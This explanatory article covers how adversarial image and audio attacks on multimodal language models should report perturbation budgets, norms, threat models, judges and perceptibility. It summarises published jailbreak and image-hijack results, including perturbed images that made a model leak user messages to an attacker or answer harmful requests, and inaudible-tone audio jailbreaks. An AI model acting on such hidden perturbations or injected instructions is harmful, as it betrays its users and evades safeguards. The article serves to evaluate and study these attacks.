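# Reporting Perturbation Budgets and Threat Models in Adversarial Image and Audio Attacks

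## What are a perturbation budget and a threat model?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by carefully choosing its input. Early work studied spam filters and programs that label photographs, while much of the recent work studies chat models that accept images and speech as well as text. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It includes the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an ordinary image or recording. Success rates can change sharply with both, so a rate reported without them is hard to interpret.

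### How pixels and sound enter a language model

A large language model processes a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that it converts into lists of numbers. A vision-language model adds images to this sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a fairly typical design with three modules. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token, and the language model processes the visual tokens together with the words of the user's request.

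According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an earlier Google model, receives an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 square patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches then leaves 256 visual tokens. With three colour values per pixel, the image consists of about 2.4 million numbers, and an attacker who controls the file can adjust each of them in small steps.

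Sound arrives as a waveform, a list of samples that record air pressure thousands of times a second. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team resamples each recording to 16,000 samples a second and converts it into a mel spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 pitch bands every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder compresses the table into one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds of audio, and the language model takes in those vectors alongside text.

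Other designs drop or replace the encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no encoder, and simple projections feed raw image patches and 40-millisecond chunks of waveform (640 samples each) directly into the language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) scales every recording to the same peak level, then uses a codec to replace each short stretch of sound with one of 4,096 stored codes. A small change to the file reaches the Gemma model largely intact, but in Apertus the rescaling can alter the size of the change, and the codec may either erase it or assign the sound a different code. Anyone who states the size of a change therefore has to say where in the processing they measured it.

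### Norms, epsilon and the three parts of a threat model

The usual definition of an adversarial example comes from research on image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier labels wrongly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) starts from a broader definition, any input that someone has designed to make a system err, and leaves the details to the threat model.

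To measure closeness, researchers subtract the original image or recording, called the reference input, from the altered one. The difference is the perturbation, and a norm measures its size as a single number. Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by 3, −4 and 0. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, here 4. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, here √(9 + 16) = 5. Epsilon (ε) is the upper limit that researchers set on the norm, and a norm-bounded attack must keep its perturbation within that limit. Interpreting an epsilon requires knowing which norm it limits. An ε of 8 under L-infinity lets every pixel value change by up to 8, while under L2 it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 8, which is far stricter.

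Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or one label in particular. Sometimes only one kind of error matters, as in malware detection, where the main concern is a malicious program that passes as harmless, not the reverse. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, to query access, where the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. With query access, the attacker may see the model's probabilities or just its top answer, and the number of queries may be capped. Capabilities cover what the attacker may do to the input, including the perturbation budget.

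Carlini and colleagues insist on all this because a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to test or trivially false. An unrestricted attacker could flip bits in the model's weights. They wrote mainly for people who propose defences, but they apply the same requirements to people who propose attacks. If a defence claims to withstand perturbations with an L2 norm up to 1.5, a successful attack with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 is worth publishing, but it refutes the claim only if its L2 norm is also at most 1.5.

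### Two measures of robustness, and how attackers search

Once the budget is precise, robustness becomes a quantity that one can write down. Carlini and colleagues give two common versions. The first is the worst-case loss within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is a reference input and *y* its correct label, a pair drawn from the data 𝒳. The altered input is *x′*, and 𝒟(*x*, *x′*) is its distance from *x*, such as the L-infinity norm of their difference. The model's output on the altered input is *f*(*x′*). The loss *L* grows as the output gets further from the correct label. The maximum is the loss at the most damaging *x′* within the budget ε, and 𝔼 is the average over the data.

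The second version turns the question round and looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\min \big\lbrace \mathcal{D}(x,x') \,:\, x'\in A_{x,y} \big\rbrace\Big]$$

The new symbol, *A* with the subscripts *x* and *y*, is the set of inputs that count as a success. If the attacker only needs the model to make an error, the set contains every *x′* that the model labels as something other than *y*. If the attacker wants a particular label *t*, it contains every *x′* that the model labels *t*.

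Suppose the smallest successful L-infinity perturbations for five images are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 20 steps on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel values. The second measure is their average, 6.4, though some researchers prefer the median, which is 3. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the first measure is the share of images on which an ideal attacker succeeds. For the same model and images, that share is 60% with a budget of 4, 80% with a budget of 8 and 100% with a budget of 32.

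Researchers can rarely compute either quantity exactly, because that would mean searching every permitted input. The *x′* an attack finds may not be the worst one, so the attack can underestimate the maximum loss or overestimate the minimum perturbation. Either error makes the model look more robust than it is.

The standard search method, projected gradient descent, needs white-box access. The gradient shows which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, clips any value outside the budget back to its edge, and repeats. With an L-infinity budget of 8, a pixel value that started at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final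 losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other methods relying on gradients alone would not find examples with much higher loss. The images were handwritten digits and very small photographs, so the result gives little support to the same claim about a chat model with billions of parameters.

### Why classifier researchers kept the change small

The perturbation budget helps define what counts as a model's mistake. If an attacker may change a photograph of a cat without limit, they can replace it with a photograph of a dog, and a classifier that then answers "dog" is correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* to explain where norm limits came from. A sufficiently small perturbation should leave the correct label unchanged, so if the model's answer switches from right to wrong, the model has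 made a mistake. This reasoning assumes that a small norm preserves the label, and researchers have to choose the norm and epsilon so that the assumption holds for their images.

An attack's success rate is informative only if the distortion is limited. Athalye and colleagues point out that with unlimited distortion, an attack on any classifier should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the attack isn't working properly.

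A norm limit does not necessarily describe a real attacker well. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticises many papers for assuming that an attacker must be stealthy and then using a norm as a stand-in for what people can perceive. Carlini and colleagues largely concede this and call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails under a small norm limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, although passing the test proves much less. Norm limits also gave the field a common standard, since two teams that used the same data, norm and epsilon were at least attempting the same task.

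### What changes with a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. The input can be text, an image or a recording. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gave an early demonstration with images, in which perturbed pictures led vision-language models to write profane or otherwise harmful text that they didn't write for clean pictures. The automated text attacks of the time could not do this reliably. Part of the reason is that gradients are much less useful for discrete text tokens than for pixel values, which can be changed in the small steps that projected gradient descent needs.

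Jailbreak research therefore uses the methods of classifier research, but the original reason for a budget no longer applies. A model should refuse a request for help with a crime whether the accompanying picture shows a cat, a cat with faint noise or plain static, so there is no correct label *y* for the perturbation to preserve. Rando and colleagues argue that the safety property depends on the input for a classifier but not for a jailbreak, because harmful output should never occur. They conclude that no norm around the input defines which attacks are worth studying.

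A researcher may still set a budget for another reason, most obviously so that a person looking at the image won't notice the change. That makes sense if the attacker plants an image for somebody else to upload, but less sense in the 2023 paper's scenario, where the attacker is the user and has nobody to hide the change from.

The other difference is how to tell whether the attack worked. Comparing two labels is enough for a classifier, but a jailbreak requires judging the reply. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, counts a jailbreak as successful when JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where P is the prompt, LLM(P) the model's reply and G the harmful goal. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases of refusal, or another language model. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless.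 Two judges can therefore produce quite different success rates from the same replies.

That figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts (one try per goal, say, or the best of twenty). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and ask what would define that probability. Their threat model contains a criterion for what counts as an undesirable reply, a distribution of requests that the attacker might make, and the constraints, resources and information under which the attack takes place. Compared with the older scheme, it mostly adds detail about the attacker's goals, because "a harmful reply", unlike "a wrong label", leaves open which requests are included and how harmful the reply must be. An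 experiment can only approximate the criterion with an imperfect judge and the distribution with a finite list of test requests. They developed the scheme for attacks made through prompts, but it seems to fit altered images just as well. Two teams could use the same epsilon and give the attacker the same access, yet measure different things because their criteria or requests differ.

### Two papers, both at 80%

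Two hypothetical papers each report an attack success rate of 80% against a vision-language model. In the first, the researchers have the model's weights. They compute a separate perturbation for each of 100 harmful requests, keeping every pixel within 8 steps of its value in an ordinary photograph. The model replies once per request. Two people read each reply and count it as a success only if it would be of real use to someone who meant harm.

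In the second, the researchers can only query a commercial model. They compute a single image on a different, open model, starting from random noise and with no limit on the change. They then send this image with each of 50 requests. They try each request twenty times and count it as a success if any reply lacks a refusal phrase. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, a chance of about 8% per try would be enough to reach an 80% success rate.

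It would be hard to say which attack is stronger. The first team had far more access and worked under much tighter limits, and the second faced a harder target with an easier test. Before comparing the figures at all, a reader would have to ask:

- Which harmful requests did each team use, and how did it choose them?
- Was there a reference input? If so, under which norm, with what epsilon and on what scale did the team measure the change?
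- Did the change have to go unnoticed, and by whom?
- Did the attackers have the weights of the model they attacked, the weights of some other model, or only its replies?
- Did one image serve for every request, or did each request get its own?
- How many attempts and replies did each request get, and how did the team turn them into one verdict?
- Who or what judged the replies, and would a harmless reply that wasn't a refusal have counted?
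- How often did the model comply with the same requests, over the same number of tries, when the picture was an ordinary one?

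## What do a norm and an epsilon say about a changed image?

Many papers on image attacks state the perturbation budget only as ε = 16/255. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and software often divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. On that 0-to-1 scale, under the L-infinity norm, ε = 16/255 lets every colour value move up or down by up to 16 of the original steps, about 6% of the range. This reading assumes a norm, a scale and several other things that the expression doesn't specify, and some of them alter the permitted change by a factor of two or more.

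### What has to accompany 16/255

The norm makes the largest difference: a single colour value that moved 16 steps would use up an L2 limit of 16/255. To convert an L-infinity limit into L2 terms, a reader needs the resolution. The L2 norm of a perturbation δ is largest when all *n* colour values change by exactly ε:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{n}, \qquad n = 3 \times \text{height} \times \text{width}$$

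An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the bound is 0.0627 × 388, or about 24.3. It grows in proportion to the width of a square image:

| Image size in pixels | Colour values | Largest L2 norm within L-infinity 16/255 (pixels from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 24.3 |
| 336 × 336 | 338,688 | 36.5 |
| 448 × 448 | 602,112 | 48.7 |
| 512 × 512 | 786,432 | 55.6 |
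| 896 × 896 | 2,408,448 | 97.4 |

An L2 limit of 24.3 spread evenly over a 512 × 512 image lets each value move by only 7 steps. Two papers can therefore have the same limit in L-infinity or L2 and differ widely in the other norm.

A larger image also gives the attacker more values to adjust. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that hide an object from a vision-language model. One version of the attack worked better and distorted the image less on LLaVA, an open model whose encoder takes 336 × 336 pixels, than on two models that take 224 × 224. They suggest the larger number of adjustable values as a possible reason.

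The meaning of an epsilon also depends on the pixel scale. Some programs scale pixels from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so a limit of 16/255 on that scale allows a change of only 8 steps in the file. Most vision encoders also normalise their input by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation near 0.27 makes every change almost four times as large, so a limit of 16/255 applied after this step allows a change of only 0.27 × 16/255, or about 4.3/255, in the actual pixels.

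The visibility of the noise also depends on the image it is added to. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, require that no value in the attacked image differ by more than ε from its value in a stated initial image, in one experiment a picture of a French village. The same condition could hold for an initial image of plain black, which has no detail to mask the noise, or of random static, in which nobody would notice it.

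Resizing an image before it reaches the model can also weaken a perturbation, so it matters whether the limit applies before or after resizing. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) perturbed images at 448 × 448 pixels under a limit of 16/255 and tested them on four open models. One of these, BLIP-2, takes 224 × 224 pixels, so the software averaged each block of four pixels into one. Averaging four unrelated changes typically halves their size, but a smooth change across the whole block survives. BLIP-2's answers showed no measurable change in any of 2,205 comparisons. Liu and Lao include resizing in one of three possible explanations, but they did not run the experiment they propose for narrowing these down.

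Saving the file changes the picture again. An ordinary 8-bit image stores only whole steps, so under a limit of 1/255 each value can go down one step, stay the same, or go up one step. Bailey and colleagues rounded their finished images to whole steps, so their results describe pictures that an attacker could save. JPEG compression does more damage. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, built pictures that made a version of the open model MiniGPT-4 carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. On one set of photographs the attack succeeded every time, but after JPEG compression at quality 75 it succeeded 12.75% of the time. Compression errors can also push some values past ε. The safest practice is probably to measure the perturbation on the final file and to list any resizing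 or compression applied before the image reaches the model.

### How much of the limit an attack uses

Epsilon is a ceiling, and an attack may stay well below it. Researchers often add the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average size of the change in decibels. With pixels from 0 to 1, the formula is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared changes over all colour values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value moves by the full 16/255, the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/16), about 24.05 dB, and no perturbation within the limit can score lower. Halving the change adds about 6 dB, so the corresponding floor is about 30.1 dB for a limit of 8/255 and 36.1 dB for 4/255.

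Liu and Lao report about 25.2 dB on every test image, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 14 steps, or 88% of the 16-step limit. Random noise spread evenly between −16 and +16 would give about 28.8 dB. To produce a root-mean-square change of 14 steps, at least two thirds of the colour values must have moved by more than 8 steps, so the perturbation used most of the budget over most of the picture.

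PSNR is the L2 norm in another form, adjusted for the number of values. At 448 × 448 pixels, 25.2 dB corresponds to an L2 norm of about 42.6, and the maximum under an L-infinity limit of 16/255 is 48.7. PSNR cannot confirm that an attack kept to that limit, because a few values could have changed by much more with little effect on the average. But if a paper reported a limit of 16/255 and a PSNR of 22 dB, one of the two figures would have to be wrong or on a different scale.

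It is worth checking that an attack stays within its stated limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines a published attack that had reduced an image classifier's accuracy almost to zero, supposedly within 8/255. The perturbations were substantially larger than that. With the limit properly enforced, the classifier kept an accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of very small photographs. This figure is preliminary, but it suggests that a classifier that had looked completely broken is partly robust.

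### Budgets that vary across the image

A single epsilon suggests that every pixel has the same limit. Yang and colleagues give 16/255 as their budget, but in their method this is an average. Their software estimates which parts of a picture matter most to its content and gives each pixel (*i*, *j*) its own limit:

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \epsilon\left(1-\lambda+\lambda\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\bar{w}}\right)$$

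The weight *w* runs from 0 to 2 and is highest for important pixels close to the centre of the main subject. Its average over the image is *w̄*, and λ controls how unevenly the software shares out the budget. With λ = 0 every pixel gets the same limit. Yang and colleagues chose λ = 0.3. If a picture's average weight is 0.75, the limit is 24/255 for pixels with the greatest weight and 11.2/255 for those with the least, while the mean limit stays at 16/255. Anyone who took 16/255 for the L-infinity norm would underestimate the change permitted in the pixels with the greatest weight.

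The method multiplies this map of limits by a second, adjustable quantity to get the perturbation. The map only works as a limit if that quantity stays between −1 and 1. The published pseudocode shows no step that keeps it there, though the code may well include one. Reporting the largest change found in the finished images would show whether the limits held.

The uneven budget doesn't seem to have helped much. It raised the success rate on four other models by one to three percentage points compared with a uniform limit. A uniform limit of 16/255 would have lowered Yang and colleagues' success rate only slightly and made their result easier to compare with others.

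### Patches, and what *Image Hijacks* found

A patch attack can change a small region of an image by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Epsilon is not useful here because any value inside the patch can be set anywhere from 0 to 255. A 60 × 60 pixel patch covers 7% of a 224 × 224 image but, with pixel values scaled to 0–1, allows an L2 change of up to 104, more than four times what an epsilon of 16/255 allows over the entire image.

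Bailey and colleagues compared patches, L-infinity limits and unlimited changes on the same model, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to which they had white-box access. Each attacked image had to work with many different requests, including ones that played no part in its making. They set the images several goals. One was to make the model reply with an exact sentence containing a web address, whatever the user asked. Another was to make it copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker. They also tested jailbreaks, and judged the replies to 100 harmful requests by hand. These are some of their success rates:

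| Constraint | Exact sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| L-infinity 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| L-infinity 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| L-infinity 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| L-infinity 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Fixed patch, 60 × 60 (7% of pixels) | 95% | 4% | not run |
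| Fixed patch, 100 × 100 (20%) | 100% | 92% | not run |
| Moving patch, 160 × 160 (51%) | 98% | 0% | not run |
| Moving patch, 200 × 200 (80%) | 99% | 36% | not run |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |

The success rate for the exact sentence rises from 0% at 2/255 to 94% at 4/255, so two papers that each tested only one of these limits would give very different impressions. If a team meant to allow 8/255 but mistakenly applied it to normalised values, the real limit would be about 2.2/255, and the attack might appear to fail completely instead of succeeding 99% of the time. A rate of 0% at 2/255 doesn't prove that no successful image exists within that limit. Liu and Lao cite earlier work by Schlarmann and Hein in which changes of only 1/255 redirected a model's captions.

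The perturbation limit an attack needs depends on its goal. Bailey and colleagues also tried to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, and scored its replies to 20 questions. The success rate was 0% at 4/255, 10% at 16/255, 40% at 32/255 and 70% at 64/255. The same model was almost wholly controllable at 16/255 when the attack had a different goal.

In the jailbreak column, the success rate falls from 92% at 8/255 to 64% with no limit. Every image permitted at 8/255 is also permitted with no limit, so an ideal attacker could not do worse when the limit is removed. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the less constrained images became too good at producing the compliant opening line used in training, after which the model didn't go on to answer the request. If they are right, the fall reflects their search method rather than the budget.

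Reporting a patch's area is not enough, because the area an attack needs also depends on whether the patch's position is fixed. When the patch stayed in one place, covering 7% of the pixels was enough for a 95% success rate on the exact sentence. When its position varied at random, Bailey and colleagues needed 51% to reach 98%, and a patch covering 29% never worked. They were considering an attacker who controls one picture on a web page while an AI assistant reads a screenshot of the whole screen. If software shrinks a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 224 × 224, a 60 × 60 patch corresponds to a conspicuous region of roughly 514 × 289 pixels on the screen. A report should therefore give the patch's size relative to the whole picture the model receives and state whether the attacker knows its position in advance. It should also describe the patch's appearance, since some of the moving patches developed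 recognisable words and objects, and these patches still worked well under added noise and JPEG compression.

### One perturbation for many inputs

Epsilon also doesn't show how many different inputs a perturbation has to work with. Researchers call a perturbation universal if it is meant to work with many requests or many images, so it helps to say which. The pictures in *Image Hijacks* are universal across requests, but each starts from its own initial image.

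VisInject involves both kinds. Liu and Lao first computed 21 pictures, each meant to make a model output a chosen phrase whatever the user asked. These pictures didn't have to stay close to any photograph, and Liu and Lao describe them as obviously fake. They then used a program from an earlier attack, AnyAttack, to turn each picture into faint noise, which they added to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots. Only this noise had to stay within 16/255. Apart from clipping at pure black and pure white, all seven images received the same noise from a given picture, which probably explains why the PSNR hardly varied.

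In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey and colleagues made the model produce a chosen phrase 99% of the time. At the same epsilon, Liu and Lao got their chosen phrase verbatim, or nearly so, in 2 of 6,615 comparisons. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models, phrases and criteria for success differ. The most obvious difference is that Bailey and colleagues adjusted the pixels directly against the model under attack, whereas the VisInject noise came from a general-purpose program that had never been fitted to the photograph or the phrase.

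### What image-quality scores measure

When the threat model requires a change to go unnoticed, papers often also report PSNR and one or more scores designed to match human vision more closely than a norm does.

PSNR does not depend on where a change falls. If every colour value in a square covering 1% of a photograph shifts by 100/255, most people would see the square immediately. Yet the PSNR is about 28 dB, which is better than the 24 dB for noise that shifts every value in the photograph by 16/255. PSNR also does not depend on the background, so the same noise scores the same in a clear sky as in long grass, where it is much harder to see.

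The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images in small overlapping windows. For a window *a* in the original and the matching window *b* in the altered image, the standard formula is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² its variance, a measure of contrast. The covariance σ_ab measures whether light and dark fall in the same places in both windows, and the small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the image is the average over all windows. Because the variances appear in the denominator, noise lowers the score far more in a flat area than in a busy one, which roughly matches how people see. SSIM often uses only brightness, so it can miss a change of colour. It also penalises a slight shift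 of the whole picture that hardly anyone would notice.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features at several layers. A score of 0 means no difference. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested how visible several kinds of attack were to people, including attacks that shift pixels sideways or alter colours. The version of LPIPS based on a network called AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements. This is fairly good evidence for using LPIPS to rank attacks by visibility, but the correlation doesn't provide a score below which a change is invisible. Scores from different networks are not interchangeable, so a paper should name the network it used.

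All three scores are averages over the image, so an obvious change can get a nearly perfect score. Yang and colleagues compared their method with an attack that writes an instruction across the picture in readable text. The text scored 0.994 on SSIM and 0.015 on LPIPS, almost perfect on both, while their own faint noise scored 0.731 and 0.184. They recognise the problem and point out that anyone can read the text. They still describe their own method as having excellent imperceptibility, based on five automatic scores and some sample pictures, with no human test. The result also depends on which score is used. The images that got 0.731 on SSIM got 0.988 on HaarPSI, another similarity measure on which 1 is perfect.

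### When no limit gave the better-looking picture

One might expect a perturbation with a limit to look better than a perturbation without one. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found that this isn't always so. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and tried to stop a model from detecting an object in a marked region while leaving the rest of the picture understandable. Their main experiments had no limit on the perturbation. They then repeated the attack on two models with L-infinity limits of 20/255 and 0.2, which is 51/255:

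| Model | Limit | Object still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP-2 | 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP-2 | none | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| InstructBLIP | 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 51/255 | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| InstructBLIP | none | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

The attack with no limit got clearly better quality scores than the attack limited to 51/255, and on BLIP-2 it also hid the object more often. A limit of 20/255 gave the best quality scores but left the object visible to the model in about a third of the pictures.

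Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the result to texture. In their sample pictures, the perturbation stands out in flat areas and is hard to see in detailed ones, so a suitable limit varies from region to region. They argue that a high limit applied everywhere can lead the search to a poor solution that visibly changes the flat areas a lot, whereas a search without any limit can find a better one.

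This is plausible, but another reason may be that their attack stops once the model no longer detects the object. A search that can make large changes wherever they help might succeed early and leave most of the picture nearly untouched, while a limited search might have to keep going and spread the change more widely. Published averages for the L2 norm, the largest single change and the number of steps would help to distinguish the two explanations. "No limit" describes only what the attack was allowed to do, so a paper that sets no budget can still report how far its finished images are from the originals.

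### What would justify the word "imperceptible"

Bailey and colleagues conclude that image hijacks are imperceptible to humans, although their experiments include changes of 32/255 and patches that fill half the picture. Liu and Lao call one of their attacked screenshots "perceptually indistinguishable" from the clean one. When they uploaded their strongest example, an attacked screenshot of computer code, to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it described distortion and artefacts. This was a single trial with a machine, and they kept no transcript, so it is little evidence of what people would see. But tests on people also give reason to doubt that attacks are imperceptible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes the routine use of "imperceptible", and observes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network.

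*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), a paper on systems that locate people's joints in photographs, includes a small study of the usual range of limits. In it, 36 people compared original and altered pictures side by side and rated each pair 1 if they could see no difference, 2 if the difference was visible but not annoying, and 3 if it was annoying. The average rating was below 2 for limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. Since 3 was the highest rating, an average above 2.5 means that more than half the ratings were "annoying". An average below 2 could still include many ratings of 2, so it doesn't show that the change was invisible.

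How visible a change is depends on the attack method as well as the limit. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack pictures, 54% of the SSA-CWA pictures, and about 30% of those from each of two versions of M-Attack. VisInject's noise program comes from AnyAttack, which is another reason to be wary of the claim about that screenshot. The percentages show how the attacks compare, not how often people would detect them. The participants believed that half the pictures were clean, but all 40 were altered. They had to pick exactly half, so the average was bound to be 50%, and an attack could have a low percentage even if all four were obvious.

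The same paper also reports a test in which participants saw 25 images altered by the newer version of M-Attack and 25 real, unmodified ones, and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They flagged 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The paper interprets the first figure to mean that 58% pass a human check. But we can't tell whether participants could see the perturbation without knowing how often they flagged clean images. A rate of 40% would mean they were more or less guessing, while 10% would mean they could often see something, even though they missed most of the altered images.

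*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) addresses several of these problems in its study design. Participants first see an example altered at 8/255, then one at 1/255, so they know what to look for and that it may be faint. They then judge 50 images, which are ten photographs in five versions each: clean, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The limits can therefore be compared on the same photographs. However, four fifths of the images are altered, so someone who always answered "altered" would be right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy would mean very little, and results need to be reported separately for clean and altered images.

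To justify "imperceptible", a paper would need to run this kind of test on the final image files, at the size and on the type of screen that the threat model implies. The test should also match what the intended viewer sees. Someone who receives a planted picture usually has no original to compare it with, so it may be enough to show that viewers can't pick out altered pictures seen on their own. Claiming that a picture is indistinguishable from the original is stronger and requires a side-by-side test. Given the findings on texture, the test should include flat images such as skies, documents and screenshots, and the paper should report their results separately.

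The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose viewers see the original and the altered picture together, say which is which, and are right in 52% of 200 trials. Chance is 50%, but the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 59%. With 1,000 trials, the margin falls to about 3 points. Both margins assume independent trials and would be wider if the same few people judged the same few pictures repeatedly.

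A visible change may also leave people unsure what the image shows, which is a separate problem. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, the attacks that fooled the classifier while staying within the 8/255 limit also changed what people saw in the picture fairly often. In those cases, the limit may not have preserved the correct label, which was its original purpose.

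## How should an audio attack state what listeners can hear?

Many attacks on audio models use an L-infinity limit, as image attacks do, but apply it to the samples of a waveform instead of to pixels. As with pixels, the meaning of epsilon depends on the scale. A 16-bit recording stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and software often divides these numbers by 32,768 so that they run from −1 to 1. An epsilon of 0.02 on that scale is about 655 steps in the file.

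Even with the scale, epsilon is a poor guide to what a person would hear. Audibility depends heavily on the carrier, the recording to which the attacker adds the perturbation. Noise with an amplitude of 0.02 may go unnoticed under loud music, because a loud sound can hide a quieter one (an effect called masking), but it would drown out a whisper recorded at a low level. Audibility also depends on frequency. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added tones with an amplitude of 0.1 at frequencies below 20 Hz or above 20,000 Hz, where people normally hear little or nothing. Such a tone may be inaudible even though its amplitude is five times that of the noise.

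*Disappeared Command* (2022), a paper on attacks against speech recognition, says that audio attacks need a much larger perturbation limit than image attacks. As a result, methods borrowed from image attacks often hide the perturbation poorly.

### Peak level and signal-to-noise ratio

A first improvement is to compare the perturbation with its carrier. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this when they attacked DeepSpeech, an open program that turns speech into text. They had white-box access and made the program transcribe recordings as phrases of their choice. Their measure is the peak level of the perturbation relative to the carrier, in decibels:

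$$\text{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

Here *x* is the carrier and δ the perturbation. At −20 dB, the largest value in the perturbation is a tenth of the largest value in the carrier. Carlini and Wagner tried ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time, with an average perturbation level of −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. The average alone doesn't show how loud the loudest perturbations were. Their 95% interval runs from −15 to −45 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about 18% of the carrier's in some recordings and about 0.6% in others.

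They took the peak measure from the image researchers' L-infinity norm and admit that it may not be perfect. One weakness is that a peak is a single sample. Speech has brief peaks with much quieter stretches between them, while a perturbation may stay near its maximum throughout. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares average power instead:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

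Suppose the carrier peaks at 0.5 and has a root-mean-square level of 0.05, and every sample of the perturbation is either +0.02 or −0.02. The peak measure is 20 log₁₀(0.02/0.5), about −28 dB, and the SNR is 20 log₁₀(0.05/0.02), about 8 dB. If the signs vary at random, listeners would hear a steady and quite obvious hiss, even though −28 dB seems quiet. The two figures differ in magnitude by 20 dB because the carrier's peak is ten times its root-mean-square level, while the perturbation's peak and root-mean-square level are equal. Readers can calculate either measure if a paper gives the peak and root-mean-square level of both the carrier and the perturbation.

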